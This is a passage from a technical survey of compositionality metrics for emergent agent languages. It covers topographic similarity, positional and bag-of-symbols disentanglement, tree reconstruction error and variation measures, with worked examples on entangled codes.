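The meaning distance is often the number of attributes on which the objects differ. The message distance is nearly always the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one message into the other. Comparing the two assumes that a small change in meaning goes with a small change in the message, counted in whole symbols.

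Positional disentanglement (posdis) comes from *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. It uses the entropy H(s), which measures how unpredictable a symbol s is, and the mutual information I(s; a), which measures how much knowing attribute a reduces that unpredictability.

posdis = average over positions j of [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes it carries the most and second most information about. The average leaves out positions whose symbol never changes. The score is 1 if each position depends on one attribute alone and 0 if each position is equally informative about a₁ and a₂. Korbak and colleagues write the formula with single concepts, such as blue, in place of attributes. Read literally, their formula would give even the trivial code a score of 0, because blue and red are equally informative about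 the first symbol. Using whole attributes avoids this problem.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, replaces the symbol in a position with nₖ, the number of times symbol k occurs anywhere in the message:

bosdis = average over symbols k of [I(nₖ; a₁) − I(nₖ; a₂)] / H(nₖ)

Bosdis suits codes in which a symbol means the same thing in every position. In the order-sensitive code, d means blue at the front and square at the back, so the number of d's is equally informative about colour and shape. That code scores 0 on bosdis and 1 on posdis.

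Context independence looks for a one-to-one match between symbols and values. For each value v, let s(v) be the symbol most closely tied to it:

context independence = average over values v of p(s(v) | v) × p(v | s(v))

The factor p(s(v) | v) falls when several symbols express the same value, and p(v | s(v)) falls when a symbol also expresses other values. In an order-sensitive code for five colours and five shapes, every message about a blue object contains d, but only five of the nine messages containing d are about blue objects. The score is therefore 1 × 5/9, or 0.56.

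Conflict count is the only one of the five for which lower is better. The analyst assigns each message position to a different attribute. For each symbol in each position, the analyst then finds the value it most often goes with, which is its principal meaning, and counts the occurrences with any other value:

conflict count = lowest total, over all assignments of positions to attributes, of occurrences that do not fit the principal meaning

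This requires a message with exactly as many positions as there are attributes.

These scores can disagree even about codes that just place symbols side by side. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni and colleagues wrote small codes for objects with two attributes, using three symbols per message. One code spreads the first attribute over two positions and scores 1 on posdis, 0.82 on topsim and 0.42 on bosdis. Its topsim is below 1 because changing a single attribute can change two symbols. Another code uses different symbols for the two attributes but varies their order, and scores 1 on bosdis, 0.75 on topsim and 0.43 on posdis.

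The codes that Chaabouni and colleagues' agents invented also got inconsistent scores. Across all successful runs, the rank correlation was 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and only 0.08 between topsim and posdis. The researchers acknowledge that natural languages do more than juxtapose context-independent symbols, but they considered this simpler notion of compositionality adequate for the state of research at the time.

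### Nine codes with known rules

Korbak and colleagues tested the scores on a wider range of codes. They wrote nine: the trivial code, six non-trivial codes, and two baselines with no rules. Most of the nine used 25 colours and 25 shapes. The non-trivial codes include the order-sensitive, negation, context-dependent, entangled and rotated codes described earlier.

The sixth is the diagonal code, which they compare to phrases such as "low brightness" and "high contrast", where one word gives an intensity and the other names what varies. Suppose we number the colours and shapes from 0 and lay the objects out in a grid. The first symbol gives the sum of the two numbers, which picks out a diagonal, and the second gives the object's place along it. With five colours and five shapes, the green circle (1, 1) has sum 2 and place 1, while the yellow ellipse (3, 2) has sum 5 and also place 1. The second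 symbol alone therefore doesn't identify the object.

The two baselines are the holistic code and a random code. Korbak and colleagues drew every symbol of the random code separately, so two objects can get the same message. In their printed sample, the gold square and the red rectangle both have the message fb.

They scored the codes on seven measures: the five above, a new receiver's accuracy on unfamiliar objects, and tree reconstruction error (TRE), which is the error left after fitting a composition rule to the messages. They repeated the scoring with five random seeds, and the scores barely changed.

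On nearly all the measures, the trivial code scored high and the baselines scored low. The non-trivial codes mostly scored low too. The five standard scores detected only the simplest of them, such as negation and order-sensitivity, and the receiver's accuracy was low for most of them. All six scored well only on TRE. Conflict count was undefined for the negation and context-dependent codes, because their messages don't have one position per attribute.

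Negation has a topsim of exactly 1 because the edit distance between two messages always equals the number of attributes that differ. Changing ax (blue box) to bx (red box) takes one substitution, changing it to a!x (blue circle) takes one insertion, and changing it to b!x (red circle) takes both. The order-sensitive code also gets the maximum score on topsim and posdis, because each position carries one attribute. These are the two codes that an analyst can redescribe as trivial by choosing different units, so their high scores are not evidence that the measures can detect operators.

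The context-dependent code cannot be redescribed this way. Different objects can share a message, and the same object can have several. Changing the receiver's need, the colour and the shape all at once can also replace just one symbol, for example e for a blue square with h for a green circle. The edit distance is then no greater than for a change of need alone.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that researchers designed most of these measures with trivial composition as the standard form. They trace this to the simplified signalling game rather than to any formal theory of composition.

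### Working out the score of an entangled code

The wrapped entangled code is a good test case because we can calculate its scores by hand. It encodes colour c and shape s together as two symbols, (c − s) mod n and (c + s) mod n, with n odd.

Two different objects with the same colour or the same shape always differ in both symbols. If Δc and Δs are the differences between two objects' colours and between their shapes, modulo n, then their first symbols match only if Δc = Δs, and their second symbols match only if Δc = −Δs. When the objects have the same colour, Δc is 0 and Δs is not, so neither condition holds. The same reasoning applies when they have the same shape.

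With n = 5, we can compare each object with 24 others:

| | Messages share a symbol | Messages share no symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Objects share colour or shape | 0 | 8 |
| Objects share neither | 8 | 8 |

Each distance is either 1 or 2. (For messages of two symbols, an edit distance of 1 can only be a single substitution.) With just two possible distances on each side, the rank correlation equals the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For any odd n, a fraction p = 2/(n + 1) of the other objects share a value with a given object, the same fraction share a symbol with it, and none do both. So

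topsim = (0 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = −p/(1 − p) = −2/(n − 1)

The score is −0.5 for n = 5 and −0.08 for n = 25. The calculation excludes pairs of an object with itself. Both distances are 0 for these pairs, so including them would raise the score for n = 5 to about −0.25. A report should therefore state which pairs it counted.

Posdis is 0 for the wrapped code because a single symbol carries no information about colour alone or shape alone, which makes both terms in the numerator 0. Bosdis is also 0, because the number of times a symbol occurs is equally informative about colour and shape. The trivial code scores 1 on all three metrics, whatever n is.

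The formulas also apply to the samples that Korbak and colleagues print for five colours and five shapes. The resulting values below are not results from their experiment, which used larger sets:

| Code | Topsim | Posdis | Conflict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order-sensitive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.10 | 0 | 26 |
| Entangled or rotated, as printed | −0.35 | 0 | 32 |
| Wrapped entangled, n = 5 | −0.50 | 0 | 40 |
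| Holistic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 23 |

The holistic code has a better conflict count than every code that mixes colour and shape, because some of its symbols happen to occur several times with the same value. For example, g begins three messages about green objects. In the wrapped code, each symbol occurs exactly once with each value, so there are no such repeats. Its conflict count of 40 is the highest possible for 25 objects with two-symbol messages.

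A posdis of 0 can have different causes. In the wrapped code, both terms of the subtraction are 0, while in the printed entangled code, each symbol carries about 0.68 bits about colour and the same amount about shape, so they cancel.

Bailey and colleagues report that a combination of bosdis, posdis and topsim could identify compositionality in Korbak and colleagues' codes. This seems to conflict with the original results, in which all three missed most of the non-trivial codes. The wrapped code scores 0 or less on each of them, and combining the three scores doesn't remove the assumption they share.

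### Comparing a code with shuffled versions of itself

For n = 25, the wrapped code's topsim of −0.08 is far below what rule-free codes typically score, even though it is close to the 0 we would expect from a holistic code. To see how much the scores of rule-free codes vary, we can keep the wrapped code's messages but reassign them to the objects at random many times. Because every object has the same number of near neighbours, the resulting scores average 0, with a standard deviation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. That is about 0.06 for the 300 pairs when n = 5, and about 0.002 for the 195,000 pairs when n = 25. The wrapped code is therefore about eight standard deviations below 0 when n = 5 and more than thirty below when n = 25.

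An analyst who shuffled the code would therefore know that it isn't arbitrary, as long as the test looked for unusually low scores as well as high ones. The result would show only that similar objects get dissimilar messages more often than they would by chance, not what the rule is.

Comparing a code with shuffled versions can also miss structure when there are few objects. With five colours and five shapes, the diagonal code's topsim of 0.10 is less than two standard deviations above 0, so a cautious analyst would not rule out chance. With 25 of each, the same rule gives a topsim of 0.29, far outside the range of shuffled codes.

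Agents do invent codes with low scores of this kind. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* examines a code that describes two attributes, each with 100 values, in messages of three symbols. Its posdis is only 0.05. The first position has a mutual information of 1.72 with one attribute and 1.95 with the other, while identifying one of 100 equally likely values takes about 4.6 in the same units. The remaining positions are similarly mixed. The agents nevertheless communicated more than 99% of new combinations correctly, so the low posdis is not evidence that they had memorised a list. Chaabouni and colleagues describe the code as highly entangled and inscrutable, and they do not give a rule for it, so it may be unlike the wrapped code.

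### One signal bit for each meaning bit

The same assumption appears in a newer paper, *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, July 2026), which simulates a chain of learners. Each pupil learns a language from part of its tutor's output and then becomes the next tutor. Meanings and signals are bit strings of equal length. A meaning bit might distinguish large from small, or black from white.

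Their measure compares every meaning bit i with every signal bit j. Let p₁ be the probability that the signal bit is 1 when the meaning bit is 1, and p₀ the probability that it is 1 when the meaning bit is 0. The remaining uncertainty is

entropy(i, j) = ½H(p₁) + ½H(p₀)

where H is 0 if the signal bit is certain and 1 if it is a fair coin toss. Each meaning bit takes the signal bit with the lowest entropy. If several meaning bits have the same best signal bit, the closest match keeps it and the others get an entropy of 1. The score is 1 minus the average entropy.

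Consider a code for three meaning bits that uses exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match:

s₁ = m₁ ⊕ m₂
s₂ = m₂ ⊕ m₃
s₃ = m₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ m₃

The code loses no information, because we can recover m₃ as s₁ ⊕ s₃, then m₂ as s₂ ⊕ m₃, and then m₁ as s₁ ⊕ m₂. For example, the meaning 101 becomes the signal 110, and these steps turn 110 back into 101. But if we know only one meaning bit, every signal bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all nine entropies are 1 and the score is 0.

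A code scores 0 for this reason only if every signal bit mixes several meaning bits. The cross-cutting code from Barrett and colleagues' game, s₁ = m₁, s₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂, scores 0.5 because only s₁, which copies a single meaning bit, adds to the score.

The assumption hardly weakens De Ponte and colleagues' baseline result. For 16-bit languages with equally frequent meanings, the score rose close to 1 within about 20 generations, and only a code that maps meaning bits to signal bits almost one to one can score that high. Low scores are harder to interpret. When some meanings were much more frequent than others, the signals for the most frequent ones took longer to conform to the general pattern, and De Ponte and colleagues describe these signals as holophrastic, or learnt as unanalysed wholes. This is plausible because a learner can memorise the signal for a meaning it meets constantly. But the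 score for an individual meaning is the fraction of one-to-one bit rules that its signal obeys, so a signal that followed some other rule would also score low.

### Choosing codes for calibration

An analyst should therefore run a measure on known codes before interpreting its score on an unknown one. These should include a trivial code, several non-trivial codes that the game could plausibly produce, a holistic code, and a random code. If the measure gives the diagonal code and the holistic code about the same score, an agent code with a similar score could be of either kind.

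The known codes should match the unknown one in their numbers of attributes, values and symbols and in message length. The diagonal code's topsim nearly triples between 5 and 25 values per attribute, although the rule stays the same. Chaabouni and colleagues think a good measure should depend little on the channel, but in their experiments both topsim and bosdis fell as the number of possible messages grew. A threshold such as 0.5 therefore doesn't carry over from one experiment to another.

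Korbak and colleagues published their codes and measures as reusable software. A single script reruns the main comparison, according to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' index page *Measuring non-trivial compositionality*. Each of their nine codes isolates one kind of rule, but an agent code may combine several. In *Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, a 2024 conference abstract, Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le propose a larger collection of grammars that range from minimal to high compositionality, some with case marking and words with several meanings. The abstract describes ongoing work and reports no results. Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le also claim that nobody had evaluated the measures empirically, overlooking Korbak and colleagues' comparison. Still, a graded set would let researchers check whether a score rises steadily as a code becomes more regular, which the nine codes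 do not allow.

Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field converge on topsim and generalisation to new combinations. They also want to widen topsim into a family of measures with different distances, partly because the usual version gives lower scores to codes with synonyms or free word order. Different distances could also help with entangled codes. If we treat the rotated code's colours, shapes and symbols as numbers and measure straight-line distances instead of counting mismatches, every message distance is √2 times the corresponding meaning distance, because (Δc − Δs)² + (Δc + Δs)² = 2(Δc² + Δs²). Topsim then rises from below 0 to exactly 1. But this works only because we know the numerical order of the symbols. The symbols in most agent codes are arbitrary labels, so an analyst would first have to find an order for them, and enough freedom in choosing that order could raise the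 score of even a rule-free code.

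## Fitting a composition rule to the messages

To compute tree reconstruction error (TRE), the analyst chooses a kind of composition function, finds the parts that make it fit the messages best, and measures the remaining error. TRE does not assume one symbol per value. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposed it because earlier researchers had judged codes by reading them or used procedures made for a single task. TRE succeeded with Korbak and colleagues' six non-trivial codes, but how much this proves depends on the function they fitted.

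### The procedure

TRE takes five steps:

1. Write down the derivation of every object, such as (blue, circle).
2. Turn every message into a vector, with one entry for each possible symbol in each position. The entry is 1 if the symbol occurs there and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give every value, such as blue, an unknown vector of the same length.
4. Choose a composition function ∘ and a distance δ between vectors.
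5. Adjust the unknown vectors until the composed vectors are as close as possible to the real messages, and average the distance that is left.

Let η stand for all the unknown vectors together, and let f̂ be the rebuilt code:

f̂(blue) = η(blue)
f̂((blue, circle)) = f̂(blue) ∘ f̂(circle)
TRE = minimum over η of the average of δ(f(x), f̂(x)) over all objects x

Korbak and colleagues write a maximum instead of the minimum, evidently by mistake. If the composition rule ∘ has adjustable parameters, the analyst fits them at the same time.

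Because the procedure infers a vector for blue, it works even if the sender never sends a message about blue alone. The error is 0 exactly when the code satisfies f((a, b)) = f(a) ∘ f(b) for the chosen ∘, and a few exceptions or a little noise raise it only slightly. Andreas also compared TRE with human judgement, using vectors that a language model had learnt for English phrases. Phrases that people rated as less compositional tended to have larger errors, though the correlation between error and rating was modest (−0.34). "Application form" had one of the smallest errors and "nest egg" one of the largest.

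For agent codes, Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents to communicate about two objects at a time, with derivations such as ((green, square), (blue, triangle)). Adding vectors would give the same result for ((green, triangle), (blue, square)), because a sum ignores grouping and order. He therefore used

a ∘ b = Aa + Bb

where A and B are matrices that the procedure fits along with the vectors.

Pairs of agents with a lower TRE lost less performance on new combinations (the correlation between TRE and the loss was 0.50), but they also earned less reward overall (the correlation between TRE and reward was 0.57). Many codes with a low TRE were useless. If a sender always sends the same message, the composition rule fits perfectly because every value can contribute a piece of that message. Reports of TRE should therefore include the agents' success rate. Agents could also generalise without a low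 TRE. Two pairs whose codes had TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 earned rewards of 0.61 and 0.59 on new combinations.

### What a sum can fit

Korbak and colleagues treat the composed vector as a list of scores, one for each symbol in each position. A softmax turns the scores z for a position into probabilities, giving symbol k the probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The distance is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability of the symbol the sender used, summed over positions. It approaches 0 as the correct symbol's score in every position rises further above the others.

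They tried three composition functions, with five random seeds each:

| Function | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + b | Much the same as linear |
| Linear | Aa + Bb | Rates all six non-trivial codes as compositional and the two baselines as not |
| Two-layer | A neural network with 50 hidden units | Also fits the random and holistic codes, but misses the context-dependent one |

Plain addition and the linear function had to give similar results because, in a derivation like (blue, circle), colours always come first and shapes second. If we replace the vector a for blue with Aa and the vector b for circle with Bb, plain addition produces the same scores as the linear function. The matrices A and B matter only when the same value can occur in different positions, as in Andreas's game.

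Korbak and colleagues attribute the two-layer network's results to excess capacity. Excess capacity explains why the network fits codes without rules, but not why it misses a code that has them. A likelier reason for the miss is that the network is hard to train, since the context-dependent derivations are nested and it has to be applied twice.

A sum can handle operators and context because the rule picks the symbol with the highest total. In the context-dependent code, a blue square gets e if colour matters and c if shape matters. Suppose the need for colour adds 10 to every colour symbol in the first position, and the need for shape adds 10 to every shape symbol. Suppose also that blue adds 1 to e and square adds 1 to c. When shape matters, c scores 11, the other shape symbols score 10, and e scores 1, so the need selects the attribute and the object supplies its value.

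The composition rule also fits the diagonal code. With n colours and n shapes numbered from 0, the code's second symbol for colour c and shape s is the smaller of s and n − 1 − c. The rule can produce this symbol by adding a heavy colour-based penalty to every symbol above n − 1 − c, a heavy shape-based penalty to every symbol above s, and a small bonus for higher numbers, which selects the highest symbol without a penalty.

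These fits depend on the distance as much as on the composition function. In his communication game, Andreas measured the absolute differences between the entries of the two vectors, so the sum has to equal the message vector itself to get an error of 0. Any additive rule of this kind must satisfy

f(blue square) + f(green circle) = f(blue circle) + f(green square)

because each side contains blue, green, square and circle once. In the trivial code, the first symbols on both sides are one h and one j. In the unwrapped entangled code, they are 0 and 0 on the left but −1 and 1 on the right. It follows that only codes in which each position depends on a single attribute can reach an error of 0, which are the codes that get a perfect score on positional disentanglement. With that distance, TRE would have much the same bias towards trivial codes as the standard scores.

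### A code that no sum can fit

Even with cross-entropy, the additive and linear versions fail on the wrapped entangled code, whose first symbol is (c − s) mod n. In a grid of the objects with a row for each colour and a column for each shape, each of the n symbols occurs exactly once in every row and column.

Let the score of symbol k be the sum of a part from the colour and a part from the shape:

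zₖ = uₖ(c) + vₖ(s)

For each object, the error is log Σ exp(zⱼ) minus the score of the right symbol. Now add up the scores of the right symbols over the whole grid. In the row for colour c, each symbol is right once, so the colour parts add up to u₁(c) + … + uₙ(c). The shape parts in each column add up in the same way. The total is therefore what we would get by replacing each right symbol's score with the mean score of all n symbols for that object, so the right symbols have no advantage on average:

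average error = average of [log Σ exp(zⱼ) − mean of the zⱼ] ≥ log n

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents. The two are equal only when all symbols have the same score, which amounts to guessing. The second symbol, (c + s) mod n, also occurs once in every row and column, so the same limit applies. For n = 25, the error can't fall below log 25, or 3.22, per symbol.

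A random code usually does better. In a random code with 25 colours, shapes and symbols, more than a third of the symbols never occur with a given colour, and more than a third never occur with a given shape. An additive rule can give those symbols very low scores, leaving about ten candidates for each object. Guessing among them lowers the average error to about 2.3 or less. With 50 symbols, which Korbak and colleagues' trivial code needs for its 25 colours and 25 shapes, the average error is about 2.1. Fitting can lower it further, because 50 vectors of 100 entries each contain 5,000 adjustable numbers, and there are only 1,250 symbols to fit.

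The wrapped code has no such accidents. Its error is the highest possible for a code with n symbols per position, because giving every symbol an equal score always yields an error of log n. If any symbol occurred twice with one colour, raising its score for that colour would reduce the error. Linear TRE therefore ranks this code, which a two-line formula defines, below an arbitrary list.

The unwrapped code, by contrast, fits as closely as we like. For the first symbol, give symbol k the score

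2k(c − s) − k²

This score equals (c − s)² − (k − (c − s))², so it is highest when k = c − s. It is also the sum of a colour part, 2kc, and a shape part, −2ks − k². For the green rectangle, with colour 1 and shape 4, the correct symbol is −3. It scores 9, while its neighbours −2 and −4 each score 8. Multiplying every score by 10 gives the correct symbol a probability above 99.9%. Replacing c − s with c + s gives the equivalent score for the second symbol.

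In the sample Korbak and colleagues print, the entangled code is the rotated code with the symbols renamed. TRE fits separate scores for every symbol, so renaming doesn't change the best possible fit, and the two codes count as one piece of evidence.

Their main experiment had 25 colours and 25 shapes, but they do not state which modulus they used. A modulus of 25 would have left the error at the level of guessing, above that of a random code, which contradicts the high rating they report. A modulus of 10 would have produced only 50 different messages for 625 objects, with an error close to that of guessing among ten symbols. They therefore very probably used the unwrapped code again. Linear TRE can detect entanglement when the symbols preserve the numerical order of the sums and differences, but it can't detect the wrapped code that Kharitonov and Baroni designed.

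### Why every code fits some function

A more flexible function could fit the wrapped code, but the two-layer network shows the risk of using one. Andreas proves that if every object has its own derivation, there is always a composition function that brings TRE to 0. For the holistic code, this function can just list the messages: blue ∘ square = ia, blue ∘ circle = hj, green ∘ square = gc, and so on. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, repeats his warning that anyone who learns the composition function must avoid such degenerate solutions.

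Semanticists had already debated a similar result about meanings. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), starts with a function m that assigns any meanings whatever to the expressions of a language. He writes s·t for the expression formed by putting s before t, and proves that there is a new meaning function μ such that

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t))
μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Under the first equation, applying the meaning of the first part to the meaning of the second gives the meaning of the whole, so the new meanings are compositional. The second equation recovers the original meaning. To prove this, Zadrozny makes each new meaning a table. The table for "high" has one entry for "wall" and another for "seas", so the idiom "high seas" becomes as compositional as "high wall". Some tables have to contain themselves, so the proof uses a version of set theory that allows this.

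Theo Janssen proved a related theorem in 1983. If a computer program could list all of a language's expressions, any assignment of meanings to them can be made compositional by replacing the language's syntax.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replies that neither theorem helps anyone who wants to explain a real language. Janssen's construction ignores the structure that the expressions already have. Zadrozny's removes the problem by giving different meanings to expressions that used to share one. Westerståhl gets the same effect in one line by taking the new meaning of an expression to be the expression paired with its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, and any assignment with that property is compositional.

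Westerståhl holds that a genuine test of compositionality needs synonyms, because an assignment isn't compositional if replacing a part with a synonym changes the meaning of the whole. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that this adds a requirement to the usual definition, that the new meaning function must preserve our earlier judgments of which expressions mean the same. They also show that a version of Zadrozny's construction gives the same new meaning to any two expressions that can replace each other everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, that a person could learn all of Zadrozny's new "meanings" without learning what any expression means in the ordinary sense.

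These objections rely on evidence that agent codes mostly lack. In an error-free code, no two objects share a message, so the mapping from derivations to messages satisfies the equation automatically, just as Westerståhl's paired meanings do. Agent codes usually have no synonymous values to exchange either. The limit therefore has to come from restricting the class of composition functions, which is also Zadrozny's remedy. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* instead proposes choosing the shortest encoding, which penalizes complicated rules.

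### Choosing the derivation, the function and the test

Zadrozny's example, in which the rule must be a polynomial, shows that the choice of derivation matters too. Suppose we build the numeral 123 by putting 3 after 12. Its value is then 10 × 12 + 3, and the same rule works for every numeral. If we build it by putting 1 before 23, we need 100 × 1 + 23, and the multiplier changes with the length of the second part. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for every numeral built this way, even though the numerals and their values are the same as before.

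The same thing happens with the wrapped code. The best additive error is log n if the derivation lists colour and shape, but it can approach 0 if the derivation lists their difference and sum modulo n. An analyst who tries many derivations and reports only the best one can therefore make a code look more regular than it is. It is safer to choose the derivation on independent grounds. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), which applies TRE to phrases in language models, takes its derivations from annotated syntax trees. In an agent game, derivations can come from the program that generates the objects or from what the receiver needs to know. Without a known derivation, Andreas notes, the analyst would have to infer a grammar and fit the vectors at the same time.

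Choosing the function class is not simply a matter of allowing more adjustable numbers. The wrapped code needs multiplication rather than addition. Place colour c on a circle at the angle 2πc/n, shape s at −2πs/n and symbol k at 2πk/n. Treat the points as complex numbers, so that multiplying two of them adds their angles. The product for an object has the angle 2π(c − s)/n, and the score

cos(2π(c − s − k)/n)

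is highest for the right first symbol. If we fit a point for each of 25 colours, 25 shapes and 25 symbols, we have 150 adjustable numbers per position. That is far fewer than the 1,250 that an additive rule has for 25 symbols, and too few to store 625 arbitrary symbols. This rule fits a code that addition can't fit at all, and leaves less room for memorising.

It is easy to design such a function when we already know the formula. An analyst facing an unknown code would have to try several, and one of them might fit by chance. To guard against this, the analyst can set aside a fifth of the combinations, making sure every individual value still appears in the rest, then fit the rule to the rest and check whether it predicts the messages that were set aside. Both Andreas and Korbak et al. instead measure the error on the same messages they used for fitting, and Andreas describes TRE as a training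 loss.

A rule that has only stored a holistic code will fail this test. The additive rule does worse than guessing on the wrapped code, because the symbol for a left-out combination appears nowhere else in its row or column. The fitting data therefore never pair that symbol with that colour or that shape, so the rule gives it a very low score for the left-out combination, where it is correct. The multiplicative rule can predict the same symbol if training finds suitable points. Low error on new combinations is therefore good evidence that the code follows a rule, but high error may only mean that the analyst chose the wrong function.

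The error is also easier to interpret when compared with the error expected without structure. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the TRE for real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, because some representations are easier to decompose regardless of the attributes. For an agent code, shuffled versions can serve as the baseline, as they did for topsim. With n = 25, the shuffled versions of the wrapped code have an additive error of about 2.4 or less, so the ratio of the code's error to theirs is above 1.3, whereas structure usually brings it below 1.

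### Learning separate operations from real messages

Approximate Compositional Reconstruction (ACRe) is Mu and Goodman's adaptation of TRE. Their senders also send messages for "red" and "triangle" alone, so ACRe can use these real messages instead of inferred vectors.

Mu and Goodman first train a small language model for each basic concept to produce the sender's messages for that concept. They then freeze these models and train another network for each of the operations AND, OR and NOT. The AND network, for example, receives a sampled message for "red" and one for "triangle", and learns to produce the sender's message for "red and triangle". It does not have to copy either message or insert a symbol for "and".

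Such a flexible network could memorise the answers, so Mu and Goodman withheld a fifth of the concepts built with AND or OR. They generated messages for these and gave them to the original receiver, which had to pick out the matching pictures. They compared its accuracy with three alternatives:

| Message given to the receiver | Set reference game | Concept game |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own message | 86% | 84% |
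| ACRe's message | 65% | 70% |
| The sender's message for the most similar other concept | 56% | 56% |
| A random message from the sender | 50% | 50% |

ACRe's messages led to 81% and 82% accuracy on the training concepts, so a good part of its fit did not carry over to new concepts. Still, it did significantly better than borrowing the message for a similar concept, and its messages shared more sequences of symbols with the sender's. It recovered about 42% of the sender's advantage over guessing (50% accuracy) in the set reference game and 59% in the concept game.

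The paper's text gives the shortfall against the sender as 16 to 20 points, but its results table gives 21 and 14. Mu and Goodman acknowledge that they can't tell whether the shortfall comes from ACRe or from irregularities in the code. They also don't report separate results for each operation. The withheld concepts all involve AND or OR, so the figures don't show whether NOT works by itself on new concepts.

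Individual messages suggest that the operations don't always resemble human ones. In one concept game, the sender's message for "yellow and triangle" combines symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" uses symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". ACRe still approximated the second message better than the alternatives did, although it had not been trained on that combination. It had learnt something about how the sender forms such messages, but Mu and Goodman could not state it as a rule that a person could apply.

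## Telling variation apart from lack of structure

A code can follow simple rules and still allow several ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a sender has two words for blue, h and k, and chooses between them at random. Its messages for a blue square and a blue circle may be hf and ki, which have no symbol in common although the objects share a colour. Free word order has a similar effect, since hf (colour first) and ih (colour last) differ in both positions. Topsim falls in both cases because similar objects get dissimilar messages. Bailey and colleagues illustrate the problem with "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same but share few words.

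Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), argues that the usual scores measure regularity, or how predictably a code gives the same meaning the same form, and that a low score may therefore mean only that a compositional code varies a lot. The thesis reprints, with few changes, a paper by Conklin and Kenny Smith, *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), which proposes separate measures for four kinds of variation.

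### The four measures

In English, "loves" and "adores" are synonyms, and "bank" is a homonym that can mean a river's edge or a financial institution. Basque has fairly free word order, so there are at least two equally good ways to arrange "Ollie saw Ernest". "Went" is entangled because it expresses an action and a tense in one form, where a regular "goed" would separate them.

To measure these in an agent code, Conklin and Smith count how often each symbol occurs in each position when the object has a given value. Let Hₚ(v) be the entropy of the symbol in position p for value v. It is 0 if the symbol is always the same and log k if all k symbols are equally frequent. Let Fₐ(p) be the average of Hₚ(v) over all values of attribute a, so that a low Fₐ(p) means that position p depends strongly on that attribute. Then

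synonymy = average over values v of [lowest Hₚ(v) in any position] / log k

freedom = average over attributes a of [lowest Fₐ(p) in any position] / log k

entanglement = 1 − average over pairs of attributes a, b of [largest |Fₐ(p) − F_b(p)| in any position] / [largest Fₐ or F_b in any position]

Homonymy is the reverse of synonymy. For each symbol, it is the entropy of an attribute's values in the position where that entropy is lowest, divided by the logarithm of the number of values. All four measures range from 0 (no variation) to 1 (maximum variation).

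For a small calculation, take five colours and five shapes, and use the digits 0 to 4 in both positions. In a code that gives colour first and shape second, knowing the colour fixes the first symbol and leaves the second open among five, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Knowing the shape does the reverse. Listing the two positions in order,

F(colour) = (0, 2.32) and F(shape) = (2.32, 0)
entanglement = 1 − 2.32/2.32 = 0

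In the wrapped entangled code, whose symbols are c − s and c + s modulo 5, knowing the colour leaves both symbols open, and so does knowing the shape:

F(colour) = F(shape) = (2.32, 2.32)
entanglement = 1 − 0/2.32 = 1

The same definitions give these scores for four codes with known rules:

| Code | Synonymy | Homonymy | Freedom | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, then shape | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
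| One symbol per value, order chosen by coin toss | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Cross-cutting code for black and white cats and dogs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wrapped entangled, n = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The names of the measures can mislead. The wrapped code has exactly one message per object and no ambiguous messages, yet it gets the maximum score for synonymy and homonymy. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which compares codes that people and large language models develop, reports synonymy, homonymy and freedom beside topsim. It describes a language as highly synonymous if all characters are equally likely to refer to a value. The wrapped code fits that description, but its symbols vary because the other attribute varies, and the sender never has a choice of words.

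Synonymy and freedom also overlap heavily. Both use the lowest entropy in any position, but synonymy finds it for each value separately, while freedom first averages the entropy over the values. Synonymy can therefore never exceed freedom, and the two are equal whenever the same position has the lowest entropy for every value of an attribute. Real synonyms in a completely fixed order raise both scores by the same amount.

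The entanglement score can be too low. In the cross-cutting code, one signal gives the colour and nothing else, and the other identifies the animal only in combination with the first. A single position like the first is enough to bring the score to 0. Conklin and Smith call their figure a lower-bound estimate, and a low value does not rule out symbols that a reader has to interpret together.

### What the agents did

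Conklin and Smith trained pairs of agents on a reconstruction game. Each meaning had a subject, a verb and an object, as in "Ollie loves Osgood", with 25 possibilities for each, or 15,625 meanings in total. The sender, a recurrent network trained with REINFORCE, wrote messages of up to six characters from an alphabet of 26. The receiver had the reverse architecture and had to recover all three parts.

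The training set contained 60% of the meanings. Another 10% were used for validation and 10% for an ordinary test on new combinations. For a harder test, Conklin and Smith chose the remaining 20% with an algorithm that made its combinations differ as much as possible from those in training. They trained 20 pairs of networks at each of three sizes, with hidden layers of 250, 500 and 800 units. The scores below come from the point in each run where accuracy on the harder test was highest. The two right-hand columns show codes they constructed for comparison.

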